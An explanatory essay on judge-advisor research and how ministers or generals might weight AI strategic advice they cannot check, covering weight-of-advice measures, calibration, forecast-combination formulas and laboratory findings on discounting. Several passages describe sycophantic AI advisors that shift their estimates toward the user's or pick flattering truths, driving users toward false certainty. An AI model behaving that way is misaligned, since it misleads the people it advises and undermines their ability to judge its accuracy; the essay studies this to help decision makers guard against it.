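# How Leaders Weight AI Strategic Advice They Cannot Check: What Judge-Advisor Research Predicts

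## The judge-advisor experiment and the problem of advice that cannot be checked

Judge-advisor research, a branch of the psychology of judgment, measures how far people move their own opinion when someone gives them advice. The person who decides is the judge, and the source of the advice is the advisor. In a typical study, the judge is a student or an online volunteer who estimates the distance between two cities, sees another person's estimate, and can then revise their own. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies with an AI system as the advisor multiplied from about 2020.

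The judge can also be a minister, a general or a chief executive, and the advisor an AI model that estimates whether an adversary will back down or which of two plans is more likely to work. The minister can't look up whether the adversary will back down as she could the distance between two cities, and she has to act before finding out, if she ever does. This raises the questions of how leaders are likely to weight such advice and which practices would help them weight it better. Almost all the evidence comes from people who are not leaders, answering questions with known answers, so how much the experiments can predict about leaders depends a good deal on how the experiments work.

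### The procedure

The set-up goes back to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. Psychologists had until then studied people who decide alone and groups of equals who decide together. As Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, explains, neither resembles a manager with a staff, where one person owns the decision and the others only recommend. The judge-advisor system keeps those roles apart and runs in three steps:

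1. The judge sees the question and gives a first estimate, with no help.
2. The judge sees the advisor's estimate.
3. The judge gives a final estimate, and may keep the first one, adopt the advice or land somewhere in between.

In one task from *General method*, a chapter of an Oxford thesis, two boxes of dots appear for 300 milliseconds. The participant marks which box held more dots and how sure they are, an advisor (in fact a computer program) picks a box, and the participant answers again. On some trials the program then reveals the correct box. One theory examined in the thesis is that people who never learn whether an advisor was right judge it by how often it agrees with them. If that holds for ministers, an AI model that tends to agree with its user would gain influence where nobody can correct it. According to the thesis, though, people rarely seek advice about anything like dots,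 and participants see far more of each advisor than they would in ordinary life.

Many of these studies have no advisor present and instead give the judge computer-generated numbers or answers collected in an earlier experiment. Treffenstädt objects that such an advisor cannot react when the judge ignores the advice, whereas a real judge may take a little of a colleague's advice just to keep the colleague willing to help. This objection is weaker for AI, because a model will keep advising a minister who ignored it last week. These experiments may therefore fit an AI advisor better than they fit a military staff.

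### Weight of advice

When the answers are numbers, researchers summarise the judge's movement with one ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a minister puts the chance that an adversary backs down at 40 percent. An AI model puts it at 70. The minister settles on 49. She has moved 9 points out of a possible 30, so the weight is 9/30, or 0.3. A minister who ignores the model scores 0 and one who adopts its figure scores 1. (In laboratory experiments between people the average sits near 0.4.)

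The ratio can be undefined or fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the model also forecasts 40, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If the model forecasts 42 and the minister ends on 43, she scores 1.5 for a trivial adjustment. If the model forecasts 70 and she drops to 34, perhaps because she distrusts it, she scores −0.2. Researchers usually exclude or adjust such cases, and this affects the result. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an experiment on forecasts, left out cases where the advice lay within five units of the first forecast, then set ratios below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. Under that rule, a person who moves away from the advice counts as having ignored it. The average weight for one of the study's AI advisors was 0.41 by this method, while a pooled estimate fitted to the forecasts from the same type of round was 0.55. A gap of that size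 between two papers may therefore reflect their methods rather than a difference in how their participants behaved.

Two cabinets can also give advice the same average weight but use it in very different ways, and the difference matters for policy. If ten ministers each move 30 percent of the way toward the model's figure, their average weight is 0.3. The average is also 0.3 if seven ignore the model and three adopt its figure outright.

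The formula does not include the correct answer, so anyone who knows the three numbers can compute the minister's 0.3 on the day she decides, without knowing what the adversary will do. The measure therefore works for advice that cannot be checked, but it cannot be used on its own to judge whether 0.3 was too much or too little.

### Choices, and advice that is not a number

Leaders often choose between distinct courses of action, such as talks or a blockade, and cannot move 30 percent of the way from one to the other. *Is It Best to Have It All* (Chang, 2014) separates judgment tasks, where the judge estimates a quantity, from choice tasks, where the judge picks an option. The simplest measure for choices is the share of final decisions that match the advice, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that this measure mixes people who followed the advice with people who already agreed with it. Suppose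 a minister makes ten decisions and agrees with the model beforehand on six. She then changes her mind on one of the other four. Her final decisions match the advice 70 percent of the time, yet she switched in only a quarter of the cases where she had disagreed. Many researchers therefore count switches.

Whether a judge switches answers is a coarse measure of the advice's influence, because a judge's opinion can shift considerably without the answer changing. Confidence ratings capture some of that shift. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then read an AI system's prediction with an explanation, and predicted and rated again. A participant who stays with "yes" but whose confidence falls from 6 to 3 has clearly been influenced by the advice.

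None of this separates good advice-taking from bad. To do that, researchers need to know which advice was correct, so they can compare how often people follow correct and incorrect advice, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does. Following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice is called discrimination, and a judge can take a great deal of advice without showing any. Unlike the weight of advice, discrimination can't be measured when nobody knows the right answer.

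Much real advice fits neither kind of task. Chang lists five kinds of advice: a recommendation for an option, a recommendation against one, neutral information, help with how to decide, and emotional support. A conversation with a language model can contain all five. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the judge-advisor framework is poorly suited to such conversations, because it requires cleanly separating what the person contributed from what the system contributed, and a long exchange has no single moment of decision. This is a serious limit, because a minister who spends an hour working through a crisis with a model and then writes down an estimate of 40 percent has no independent first estimate. The model may already have shaped which outcomes she considered, and a weight computed from that point on would not include this influence.

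### Calibration and the Brier score

Deciding how much weight an advisor deserves requires a measure of how good the advisor is. There are two standard measures for probabilities.

Calibration is how closely an advisor's stated confidence matches how often its claims are true. If an advisor states 70 percent confidence in each of a hundred claims, about seventy should be true. If only fifty-five are, the advisor is overconfident.

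The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a study of national security officials, Friedman (2025) gives the example of a probability of 0.75 on a true statement, which scores (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625. On a false statement, the same probability would score 0.5625. Answering 50 percent to every question always scores 0.25, which is a useful benchmark for a forecaster who knows nothing. These figures use a scale from 0 to 1. Some researchers add the squared errors for the event and for its absence, which doubles every score and gives a scale from 0 to 2. A score of 0.3 is therefore worse than always answering 50 percent on the first scale but better on the second, where that benchmark is 0.5.

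An advisor who says 70 percent on each of ten questions gets an average score of (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21 if seven of the events happen. If only five happen, the average is 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 the advisor would have gotten by saying 50 percent every time.

Good calibration is not enough to make advice useful. If half the statements in a set are true, an advisor who always says 50 percent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which ones are true. An advisor who says 90 percent for the true statements and 10 percent for the false ones is slightly underconfident, with a squared calibration error of 0.01, but is useful because the answers separate true statements from false ones.

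### Why nobody can check the advice

Advice is unverifiable when the judge cannot establish whether it is correct before acting on it, and often cannot do so afterwards. Several separate obstacles can prevent a leader from verifying advice.

One reason advice cannot be checked is delay. An AI model may advise that a guarantee to a small ally will deter attack for twenty years, and the minister who signs it will have left office long before anyone can tell whether it did. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) covers the extreme case, forecasting threats to humanity's survival, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

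Leaders may eventually see how the course they chose turned out, but they never learn how the alternatives would have gone. Suppose the model recommends a blockade over talks, the minister orders the blockade, and the adversary backs down. Talks might also have worked, and with fewer resources. The same problem affects warnings. If the model predicts an attack, the minister mobilises, and no attack comes, the warning may have been a false alarm, or the mobilisation may have deterred the attack.

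A single outcome, even a prompt and public one, can settle very little. Friedman's example is a general who gives himself a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and loses. He may have judged badly, or he may have judged well and been unlucky, since a sound 70 percent forecast fails three times in ten. In the minister's case, suppose that either her 40 percent or the model's 70 percent is the true chance that the adversary backs down, and that the two looked equally plausible at the start. If the adversary backs down, the probability that the model's figure is correct rises from 50 percent to about 64 percent (odds of 0.7/0.4, or 1.75 to 1). If the adversary stands firm, it falls to about 33 percent. Even if the model were right, it would take about sixteen independent crises with the same pair of forecasts, more than any minister faces, before the odds in its favour could be expected to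 reach 20 to 1. The usual remedy is to pool many judgments, but as Friedman notes, important events in national security are rare, officials seldom state explicit probabilities, and the most important judgments are often classified.

Secrecy also does harm before the decision. The minister may not be allowed to see the intercepts behind an assessment, or the model may have had no access to them, and either way she cannot trace the reasoning back to its evidence. Agencies could still track internally how accurate their assessments prove, but according to Friedman, the US intelligence community has traditionally resisted proposals to do so systematically, on the grounds that the results could expose analysts to excessive criticism. More openness would not always help. Intelligence scholars distinguish puzzles, which the right information would solve, from mysteries, which no amount of information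 would. For example, whether an adversary has moved its missiles is a puzzle, but whether its president will back down is a mystery if he has not yet made up his mind.

Finally, some questions depend on values, such as how many casualties a port is worth or whether a ceasefire that leaves the adversary in place is a success. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that without a benchmark for a correct answer, overreliance on a model becomes harder to detect and possibly more consequential. They propose asking, after a suitable interval, whether users achieved their goals. That could work for career advice, but it works less well for a war whose goals the cabinet disputes.

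### What a record on other questions can do

A leader who cannot check a piece of advice might still look at the advisor's record on other questions. A good record helps most when the advice concerns a single event, because skill can be estimated from several hundred scored forecasts but not from one crisis. It helps somewhat when the outcome is delayed, provided that skill at forecasting months ahead carries over to forecasting decades ahead. When the evidence is secret, a record helps only if the advisor earned it on similar material, since a model that interprets public news well may not interpret intercepts well. When the advice compares a course taken with one not taken, the record can cover only forecasts about courses that leaders did take, which is at best half of the comparison. A record cannot show whether the values behind a recommendation are right, although it can support the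 factual claims the recommendation rests on.

Some evidence suggests that calibration on easy-to-score questions is informative about calibration on questions that are harder to score. The officials in Friedman's study were overconfident about present-day facts and at least as overconfident in their forecasts. But this pattern across a group of people does not show that a particular model that is well calibrated on one kind of question will be well calibrated on another.

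Forecasters can be scored against each other when the outcome will never be known. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, had forecasters predict other forecasters' forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, if forecasters all expect each other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on, and the method also works for "what if" questions and distant outcomes. In the first of two studies, forecasters using this method were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. This is encouraging, but accuracy can only be tested on questions whose answers become known. On a question whose answer never becomes known, forecasters who share a blind spot would score well for agreeing with each other even though they were wrong.

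An AI advisor's track record is harder to use because developers often replace their models, and the record a minister consults may belong to an earlier one. Testing the new model on past crises is quick, but if its training data included how those crises ended, a good score may reflect memory instead of judgment.

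## Mathematical models of how much weight advice deserves

If we assume how accurate the judge and the advisor usually are, we can use a mathematical model to tell whether a weight of advice was too high or too low without knowing the correct answer. That assumption is hard to defend when the advice cannot be checked, so the main question is how much weight advice should get under these models when the judge does not know how good the advisor is.

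### The best weight for two estimates

Suppose a minister has to estimate how many days a blockaded port can hold out. She makes an estimate, an AI model makes another, and she settles on a mixture:

final estimate = (1 − w) × her estimate + w × the AI's estimate

Here w is the weight of advice. Assume that both estimates are unbiased, so that the errors of each average zero over many questions. Let sJ be the spread (standard deviation) of her errors and sA the spread of the AI's. Let r be the correlation between the two sets of errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. The expected squared error of the mixture is then

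(1 − w)²·sJ² + w²·sA² + 2w(1 − w)·r·sJ·sA

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Setting its slope to zero gives the weight at the lowest point:

w = (sJ² − r·sJ·sA) / (sJ² + sA² − 2r·sJ·sA)

Economists have combined forecasts this way for decades. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, credits the method to Bates and Granger (1969). *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still starts from their weights and their assumption that forecasts are unbiased.

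Suppose the minister's errors have a spread of 10 days and the AI's a spread of 8, and the errors are unrelated. The best weight is 100/164, or 0.61, and the expected squared error is 39. Alone, the minister would have 100 and the AI 64. She should therefore keep 39 percent of the weight on her own estimate even though the AI is better, because her errors and the AI's partly cancel. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, show that this holds for any two independent, unbiased estimates: neither should ever get a weight of zero. (A choice between talks and a blockade needs a different model, in which the leader accepts or rejects the advice outright.)

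### Shared errors, and an AI that has seen the leader's estimate

Now suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.6, perhaps because the minister and the AI both rely on the same report about the port's grain stores. The best weight on the AI's estimate rises to 52/68, or 0.76, and the squared error rises to 60, against 64 for the AI alone. Combining the two estimates is now barely better than adopting the AI's, because the minister's estimate no longer corrects much of the AI's error. At a correlation of 0.8, the best weight reaches 1 and her estimate contributes nothing. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) proves that an average of two unbiased forecasts, with some weight on each, can improve on both only if the correlation between their errors is below the ratio of the smaller spread to the larger, which here is 8/10.

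If the minister and the AI are equally good, with spreads of 10 each, the best weight for the AI's advice is 0.5 at any correlation below 1. The squared error is then 50 when their errors are unrelated, 80 at a correlation of 0.6 and 95 at 0.9, compared with 100 for the minister alone. An equally good AI that makes the same mistakes as the minister is therefore hardly worth consulting. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) found a similar pattern in a simulation. On its measure of information, an advisor who shared the judge's bias scored 14.63, an unbiased one 14.74, and one with the opposite bias 15.78.

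A minister can create the correlation by showing the AI her estimate before asking for its own. Suppose the AI's independent estimate would have had a spread of 8, but the AI reports a figure halfway between that estimate and hers. If she gives the report a weight of 0.61, as before, only half of that weight goes to the AI's independent estimate, and her squared error is 54 instead of 39. To get back to 39, she would have to move past the AI's figure, to 1.22 times its distance from her own. She can only do that if she knows how far the AI shifted toward her. If the AI just repeats her number, no weight will improve her estimate. Experiments on language models, which a later section covers, suggest that this kind of sycophancy is common.

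Sycophancy can also make a leader too sure of herself. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) considers a perfectly rational user who states a hypothesis and gets back an example that the AI generated as if the hypothesis were true. She mistakes the example for new evidence about the world and updates her beliefs. Batista and Griffiths prove that her updated beliefs, averaged over the hypotheses she might state and the examples she might receive, equal her original beliefs, so such users make no progress toward the truth on average. But a user who keeps receiving examples built on the same hypothesis becomes more and more certain of it. A minister who suspects that the adversary is bluffing, and gets a series of historical parallels chosen to fit that suspicion, could end up certain without being any more likely to be right.

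In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations about a yes-or-no question. In each round, the user says which answer she leans toward. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each pointing to the truth 60 percent of the time, and reports one to her. A sycophantic reply is whatever would most strengthen her stated view, true or not. The user starts at 50 percent, updates rationally for 100 rounds, and counts as deluded if she ever reaches 99 percent confidence in the wrong answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, and in half of the conversations when all of them were.

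Chandra and colleagues then barred the chatbot from stating anything false. This reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to report. When the simulated user leans toward the wrong answer, an impartial chatbot gives her evidence for it 40 percent of the time. A truthful but sycophantic one does so whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence supports that answer, which is 64 percent of the time. A user who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, and rationally estimated how much, did better but remained vulnerable. Unlike a minister, who has a staff, the simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot. A minister who knew that every reply was truthful but chosen to please her should treat agreement as weak evidence (odds of about 1.3 to 1) and disagreement as much stronger evidence (2.25 to 1).

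### What discounting costs

In laboratory experiments, people usually give advice less weight than the formula does. Suppose a minister and an AI make independent errors, each with a spread of 10. Giving the AI's advice a weight of 0.3 produces a squared error of 58, a small increase over the 50 at the best weight of 0.5. If the AI's spread is only 5, the best weight is 0.8 and the squared error falls to 20, but a minister who stays at 0.3 gets 51. Discounting advice therefore adds little error when the advisor is as good as the minister but a lot when the advisor is much better, so it matters more as AI models improve.

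An average weight of 0.3 can produce a larger error than if every minister gave the advice that weight. If seven of ten ministers ignore an equally good AI and the other three adopt its figure outright, their expected squared error is 100 instead of 58. This is the same error they would have without advice, because none of them combined the two estimates.

Bednarik and Schultze also examined what happens when the judge misjudges the advisor's relative accuracy. Suppose the minister overrates her own accuracy relative to the AI's by a factor of three, measured in squared error. With an AI whose spread is 8, she gives the advice a weight of 0.34 and gets a squared error of 51, not far above the 39 that the best weight would give. If she instead picked whichever estimate she thought better, she would pick her own, and her squared error would stay at 100. With an AI whose spread is 5, the same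 mistake gives a weight of 0.57 and a squared error of 27, still better than the 31 from a plain average. In general, Bednarik and Schultze find that a plain average is the better choice only when the two accuracies are close or hard to tell apart.

### When the leader does not know how good the advisor is

These calculations require some idea of the AI's accuracy. Suppose the minister knows that her own spread is 10, but the AI's is equally likely to be 5 or 20 and she can't find out which. If she could, she would use a weight of 0.8 for the good AI and 0.2 for the bad one, with expected squared errors of 20 and 80, an average of 50. Since she can't, she needs one weight for both cases. The formula still applies if she averages the AI's two squared spreads, which gives (25 + 400)/2 = 212.5. The best single weight is then 100/312.5, or 0.32, and the expected squared error is 68.

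Heavy discounting can therefore be rational when advice cannot be checked. The AI in this example is equally likely to be twice or half as accurate as the minister. If she treated it as an equal and averaged their estimates, her squared error would be 78, because at a weight of 0.5 a bad advisor does more harm than a good one does good.

Not knowing the AI's quality raises the expected error from 50 to 68, and an imperfect test removes less of that increase than one might expect. A test that correctly identified the AI as good or bad nine times in ten would lower the expected error to 58, and one that was right eight times in ten would lower it to 63. Even after a favourable result, the AI might still be bad, so its advice deserves less weight than advice from an AI known to be good.

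The minister can still use the distance between the AI's figure and her own as a clue. *Why do people give less weight to advice* (Ravazzolo and Røisland, 2010) shows that it can be rational to give distant advice less weight when the judge knows her own competence better than the advisor's. In the example, if the minister has no other information about the port, the best weight is about 0.59 when the two figures are 5 days apart and about 0.27 when they are 30 days apart. Varying the weight with distance lowers the expected error from 68 to 63. People's actual weights depend on distance in a more complex way, according to *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*. Unfortunately, under this rule an AI model that shifts its figure toward the minister's will look more reliable and get more weight, while an accurate model that disagrees sharply with her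 will get little, even though that is when she most needs its advice.

### Changing the assumptions

The case for heavy discounting depends on the numbers chosen for the example. Each row of this table changes one thing in the example and shows the result.

| Assumption | Best single weight | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Minister's spread 10; AI's 5 or 20 | 0.32 | 68 |
| The bad AI's spread is 10, not 20 | 0.62 | 38 |
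| The bad AI's spread is 40 | 0.11 | 89 |
| The minister's own spread is 20 | 0.65 | 139 |
| The minister's own spread is also 5 or 20, and she does not know which | 0.50 | 106 |
| The errors have a correlation of 0.6 | 0.15 | 96 |
| The AI also leans 10 days in one direction, and she cannot correct for it | 0.24 | 76 |

The rows about the minister's own accuracy do the most to weaken the case for discounting the AI's advice. Not knowing the AI's accuracy justifies caution only if she knows her own. If she is equally unsure of both, the best weight returns to 0.5. This is a serious problem for leaders because the conditions that stop a minister from learning how accurate the AI is also stop her from learning how accurate she is, and the national security officials in Friedman's study were overconfident. If she believes her spread is 10 but it is really 20, she gives the AI's advice a weight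 of 0.32 and the squared error is 207. A weight of 0.65 would have reduced it to 139.

The row with correlated errors supports more discounting. If an AI of unknown quality shares many of the minister's errors, its advice deserves a weight of only 0.15 and reduces her expected error only from 100 to 96.

An AI model can also be biased, for instance by consistently overestimating how long besieged ports hold out. If the minister knew the size of the bias, she could subtract it, but nobody can measure it when the answers can't be checked. The effect of the AI's bias also depends on hers. In the earlier example, with spreads of 10 and 8 and unrelated errors, the lowest possible squared error was 39. If the minister and the AI both estimate 6 days too high on average, it rises to 75, because no weighting between the two removes an error they share. If she estimates 6 days too high on average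 and the AI 6 days too low, it is only 40, because the biases almost cancel. The minister would see less disagreement when they share a bias, and might well feel more confident.

The formula also gives the same penalty to an estimate that is ten days too high as to one that is ten days too low. But a minister who overestimates may lose the port, while one who underestimates may only send supplies too early. *Forecast combinations* reports that the best weights depend strongly on this kind of asymmetry.

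### Discounting as a defence

The models so far assume that the advisor is honest, if sometimes bad. In *Exploring Social Metacognition*, the Oxford thesis with the dot-counting task, Jaquiery (2021) argues that people discount advice because in ordinary life it may be deliberately misleading, carelessly prepared or misunderstood. Jaquiery tests this idea in the chapter *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context* by simulating evolution over 100 generations. Each of 1,000 agents makes 60 estimates, combining its own with another agent's according to an inherited weight. Agents that perform better are more likely to pass on their weight, with occasional small mutations. The agents get no feedback and can't learn which advisors are good, so the simulation is a fair match for advice that can't be checked.

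Discounting evolved in all three situations. The average weight of advice fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 when advisors gave an extreme answer on the wrong side of the truth in fewer than 1 percent of cases. It fell to the same range when advisors were honest but their estimates were about 30 percent noisier than the judges' own. Some discounting evolved even among equally able and honest agents when some of them exaggerated their confidence and others did not, so that agents misread one another.

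The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. By the formula above, wildly wrong advice in fewer than 1 percent of cases should lower the best weight only from 0.5 to about 0.48, and 30 percent more noise should lower it to about 0.4. Jaquiery notes that the method of selection matters. If the single best agent in each generation had produced all of the next, the winner each time would probably have been a completely trusting agent that happened never to receive bad advice. Political careers may work a little like this, since a leader can rise by trusting an advisor who was lucky.

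People adjust their caution to the advisor. In a small experiment from the following chapter, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, 17 participants estimated the dates of events with help from two advisors. They were told that one would always give the best advice it could and that the other might sometimes mislead them, but a program generated both sets of advice in the same way. Participants gave advice they rated as honest a weight of 0.67 when it came from the first advisor and 0.48 when it came from the second. A warning label on an AI model might therefore lower the weight people give to its good advice as well as its bad advice.

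Jaquiery accepts that people in these experiments would have earned more by taking more advice. In Yaniv and Milyavsky's *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, students estimated historical dates and earned a bonus for each estimate that was more accurate than average. They gained a good deal from seeing other students' estimates, but would have gained more by ignoring the estimates furthest from the group's consensus instead of those furthest from their own. Jaquiery argues that people discount advice in the laboratory out of habits that protect them elsewhere.

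*Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (Soll and Mannes, 2011) makes this answer harder to accept in full. Participants averaged when they combined two other people's estimates but often ignored advice when they revised their own, even though the feedback on accuracy was identical. Doubt about accuracy therefore can't be the whole explanation. Jaquiery could still say that a person's own estimate, unlike advice, carries no risk of deception. But even if discounting advice helps people on average over a lifetime of human advisors, that is weak grounds for giving a particular AI model a weight of 0.3. The minister would need reasons to think this model is likely to mislead her, to be much less accurate than she is, or to express confidence in a way she misreads.

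### Advisors who expect to be discounted

The formula assumes that the advisor's figure is an honest estimate, but a human advisor who expects the minister to discount the figure can exaggerate it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* models an advisor who knows that the decision maker may also consult a personal AI, and who can predict its recommendation. The decision maker averages her own prior view, the advisor's figure and, if she consults it, the AI's figure, weighting each by how precise she believes it to be. The advisor picks the figure that will bring her final decision as close as possible to a target.

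Suppose the minister expects the port to hold out for 30 days, her chief of staff believes 40, and she gives the two views equal weight. If he reports 40, she will settle on 35, so he reports 50 to bring her to 40. Now suppose she also consults a personal AI, which he knows will estimate 25, and weights all three figures equally. He then has to report 65 to bring the average to 40. If she consults the AI only half the time, his best report is about 55, and she settles on about 42 without the AI and 37 with it. His report can therefore range from 50 to 65, depending on how often she consults the AI, while his belief stays at 40.

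Part of this error comes from his not knowing whether she will consult the AI, and that part disappears if she always or never does. In this example it is largest when she consults the AI 60 percent of the time. More trust in the AI always increases this error, but his exaggeration grows at first and then shrinks, because he has too little influence left for it to work. A leader could remove the uncertainty by telling her staff when she uses the AI, but that would help the chief of staff equally whether he is aiming at the truth or at the answer his ministry prefers. The model also assumes that she never notices the exaggeration. If she did, she might discount his advice more heavily, and he might then exaggerate more.

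The accompanying experiment gives only limited support for this strategy. Its 69 participants, who took part for a university course, saw recommendations labelled as coming from an "enterprise AI", which played the advisor, and a personal AI. When both appeared, participants gave a weight of 0.35 to their own forecast, 0.37 to the enterprise AI's and 0.28 to the personal AI's. Shifting the enterprise AI's figure to offset the personal AI's error lowered the average final error from 30.3 to 24.9, but the 95 percent interval for the difference ran from a reduction of 15.4 to an increase of 4.5. The researchers also calculated the offsetting figure from the correct answer, which a minister's chief of staff would not have.

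## Laboratory experiments on advice between people

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 129 datasets, covering 17,296 people, and found a mean weight of advice of 0.39 (95 percent interval 0.37 to 0.42). An advisor who is as accurate as the judge deserves a weight of 0.5, so people usually lose some accuracy by giving less. Psychologists use the term egocentric discounting for giving advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, in favour of one's own first estimate. Whether this is irrational depends on what the judge can reasonably assume about the advisor.

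The narrow interval applies only to the average, and individual experiments vary far more. Bailey and colleagues' estimates of that variation imply that about 95 percent of comparable experimental conditions would have true average weights between 0.07 and 0.71. Predicting that a particular cabinet will give an AI model's advice a weight of 0.39 would therefore be little better than guessing, and knowing what raises or lowers the weight is more useful. The average is also probably a little too high, because studies with low weights seem to be missing from the published record and researchers usually record a weight of zero, rather than a negative one, when people move away from advice.

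### When a description is all the judge has

Across all the studies, only the experimenters' description of the advisor independently predicted the weight of advice. Judges moved 32 percent of the way toward the advice when the description suggested low quality (such as a novice), 37 percent when it was neutral (such as "another participant"), and 48 percent when it suggested high quality (such as an expert or the average of many people's estimates). The judges' age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference.

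This matters for advice that nobody can check, because a minister who cannot score an AI model's forecasts still hears descriptions of the model from its developer and her own staff. Take the minister whose estimates of how long a blockaded port can hold out have a spread of 10 days, and suppose that praise for the model raises the weight she gives its estimates from 0.37 to 0.48. If the model's independent estimates have a spread of 5 days, the praise lowers her expected squared error from 43 to 33. If their spread is 20 days, it raises her error from 94 to 119, which is worse than the 100 she would have with no advice.

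Bailey and colleagues go further and conclude that perceived accuracy affects how much weight judges give advice, while actual accuracy does not. The evidence that actual accuracy has no effect is thin, because they could code it for only 35 percent of the results and left it out of their main analysis. Judges can sometimes spot very bad advice without help because it looks implausible. This gives leaders some protection against an AI model's implausible forecasts, but not against forecasts that are wrong by a believable amount.

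An unflattering description of the advisor had surprisingly little effect (32 versus 37 percent). The paper reports a significant difference in one test but treats the two groups as equal in its discussion. Bailey and colleagues suggest that people already treat an unknown advisor as probably bad. If so, telling a minister who knows nothing about a model that it is unreliable may not much change how she weights its advice.

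When the description was neutral, people gave advice a weight of 0.55 on subjective or uncertain quantities, such as future coffee sales or ratings of physicians, and 0.35 on matters of fact. Leaders may therefore discount advice less than the overall average suggests on a question like whether an adversary will back down. But the two weights come from different studies, which may differ in other ways, and the 0.55 figure combines ratings with forecasts, even though only forecasts can eventually be proved right or wrong.

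When judges have no evidence of an advisor's accuracy, they may also rely on cues unrelated to it. *Trust is a two way street* proposes that people follow advisors who show trust in them, a cue that a flattering AI model could easily supply.

When judges can see how an advisor performs, they rely on the advisor's reputation rather than on a description of the advisor. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured the weight of advice in three studies and, in a fourth, how much people would pay for it. In the first, students dated 15 historical events, such as the discovery of the Dead Sea scrolls, saw another person's answer to each and then answered again. They earned a small bonus for every answer that was more accurate than average. Students discounted the advice, and across the studies people formed an opinion of an advisor quickly and lowered it more readily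 than they raised it. For an AI model whose strategic advice nobody can score, this suggests that one conspicuous mistake on a side question that can be checked could reduce its influence more than a run of good answers would increase it.

People also seem to assess advice better than they use it. In *Using advice and assessing its quality*, Harvey et al. (2000) gave people advice from four sources and asked them to make a judgment and estimate how likely each piece of advice was to be correct. Combining the advice according to those estimates produced better answers than the people's own judgments.

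### Choosing, averaging and sharing responsibility

Few people habitually move about two-fifths of the way toward advice, even though the average weight is 0.39. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people mostly either choose one of the two estimates or average them, so the weights cluster around 0, 0.5 and 1. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) compiles the frequencies from Soll and Larrick's work and three other studies. People rejected advice outright 25 to 60 percent of the time and adopted it outright 2 to 13 percent of the time. In Soll and Larrick's experiments, participants averaged the estimates in 17 to 25 percent of cases.

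Soll and Larrick also worked out when averaging two estimates works better than choosing one. This depends on how likely the judge is to pick the better estimate, how much the two sources differ in accuracy, and how far their errors overlap. Averaging was the more effective strategy, which surprised Soll and Larrick. Choosing works well for a judge who can recognise the better estimate, but a minister can't do that when the advice is unverifiable. If she behaves like the participants, she will still often choose one estimate, usually her own.

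How much advice people take can depend on the stakes and on whether they want to share the decision. In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) gave people low, medium or high levels of training in judging the severity of disease outbreaks, then removed all feedback and offered them advice. Even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. All judges took more advice from advisors who were more experienced than they were, and they took more as the difference in experience grew.

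Experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments as on the others, which Harvey and Fischer interpret as sharing responsibility when an error would be serious. If leaders do the same, an AI model would have the most influence on the most important decisions, whether or not its advice is better on those. The absence of feedback makes this experiment more like a minister's situation than most. However, its judges had already learned the task and had some idea of their own skill, whereas few ministers have practised ending blockades.

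### Distance from the first opinion

Early studies found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own estimate. Yaniv's *Receiving other people's advice* (2004) reports this, and also that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more heavily. Later studies found instead that people give the most weight to advice at moderate distances and little weight to advice that is very close or very far away. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (Schultze and Chen, 2025) found this later pattern again in a study of 83 German students, and it held after excluding trials on which either the judge or the advisor was merely guessing.

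In *Seeking advice*, Hütter and Ache (2016) tested how people weight advice close to their own estimates. They asked 35 students to estimate the calories in various dishes, then showed them advice that differed from their answers by about 31 calories on some trials and 242 on others. The students gave the close advice a weight of 0.05 and the distant advice 0.17. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the weight becomes erratic when the advice nearly matches the initial estimate, and the result reversed when Hütter and Ache included extreme values. The weight is also a poor measure of the influence of close advice, since the estimate has little room to move toward it.

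Advice close to a leader's own estimate can affect her confidence. A minister who puts the chance of an adversary backing down at 40 percent, and gets an estimate of 43 percent from an AI model, may keep her figure and feel surer of it. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* finds that such agreement can make overconfidence worse, because people tend to be overconfident before they hear any advice. She may move partway toward an estimate of 65 percent, but an estimate of 97 percent is more likely to make her doubt the model. A sycophantic model whose estimates are always near hers could therefore have a very low measured weight of advice while making her much more certain.

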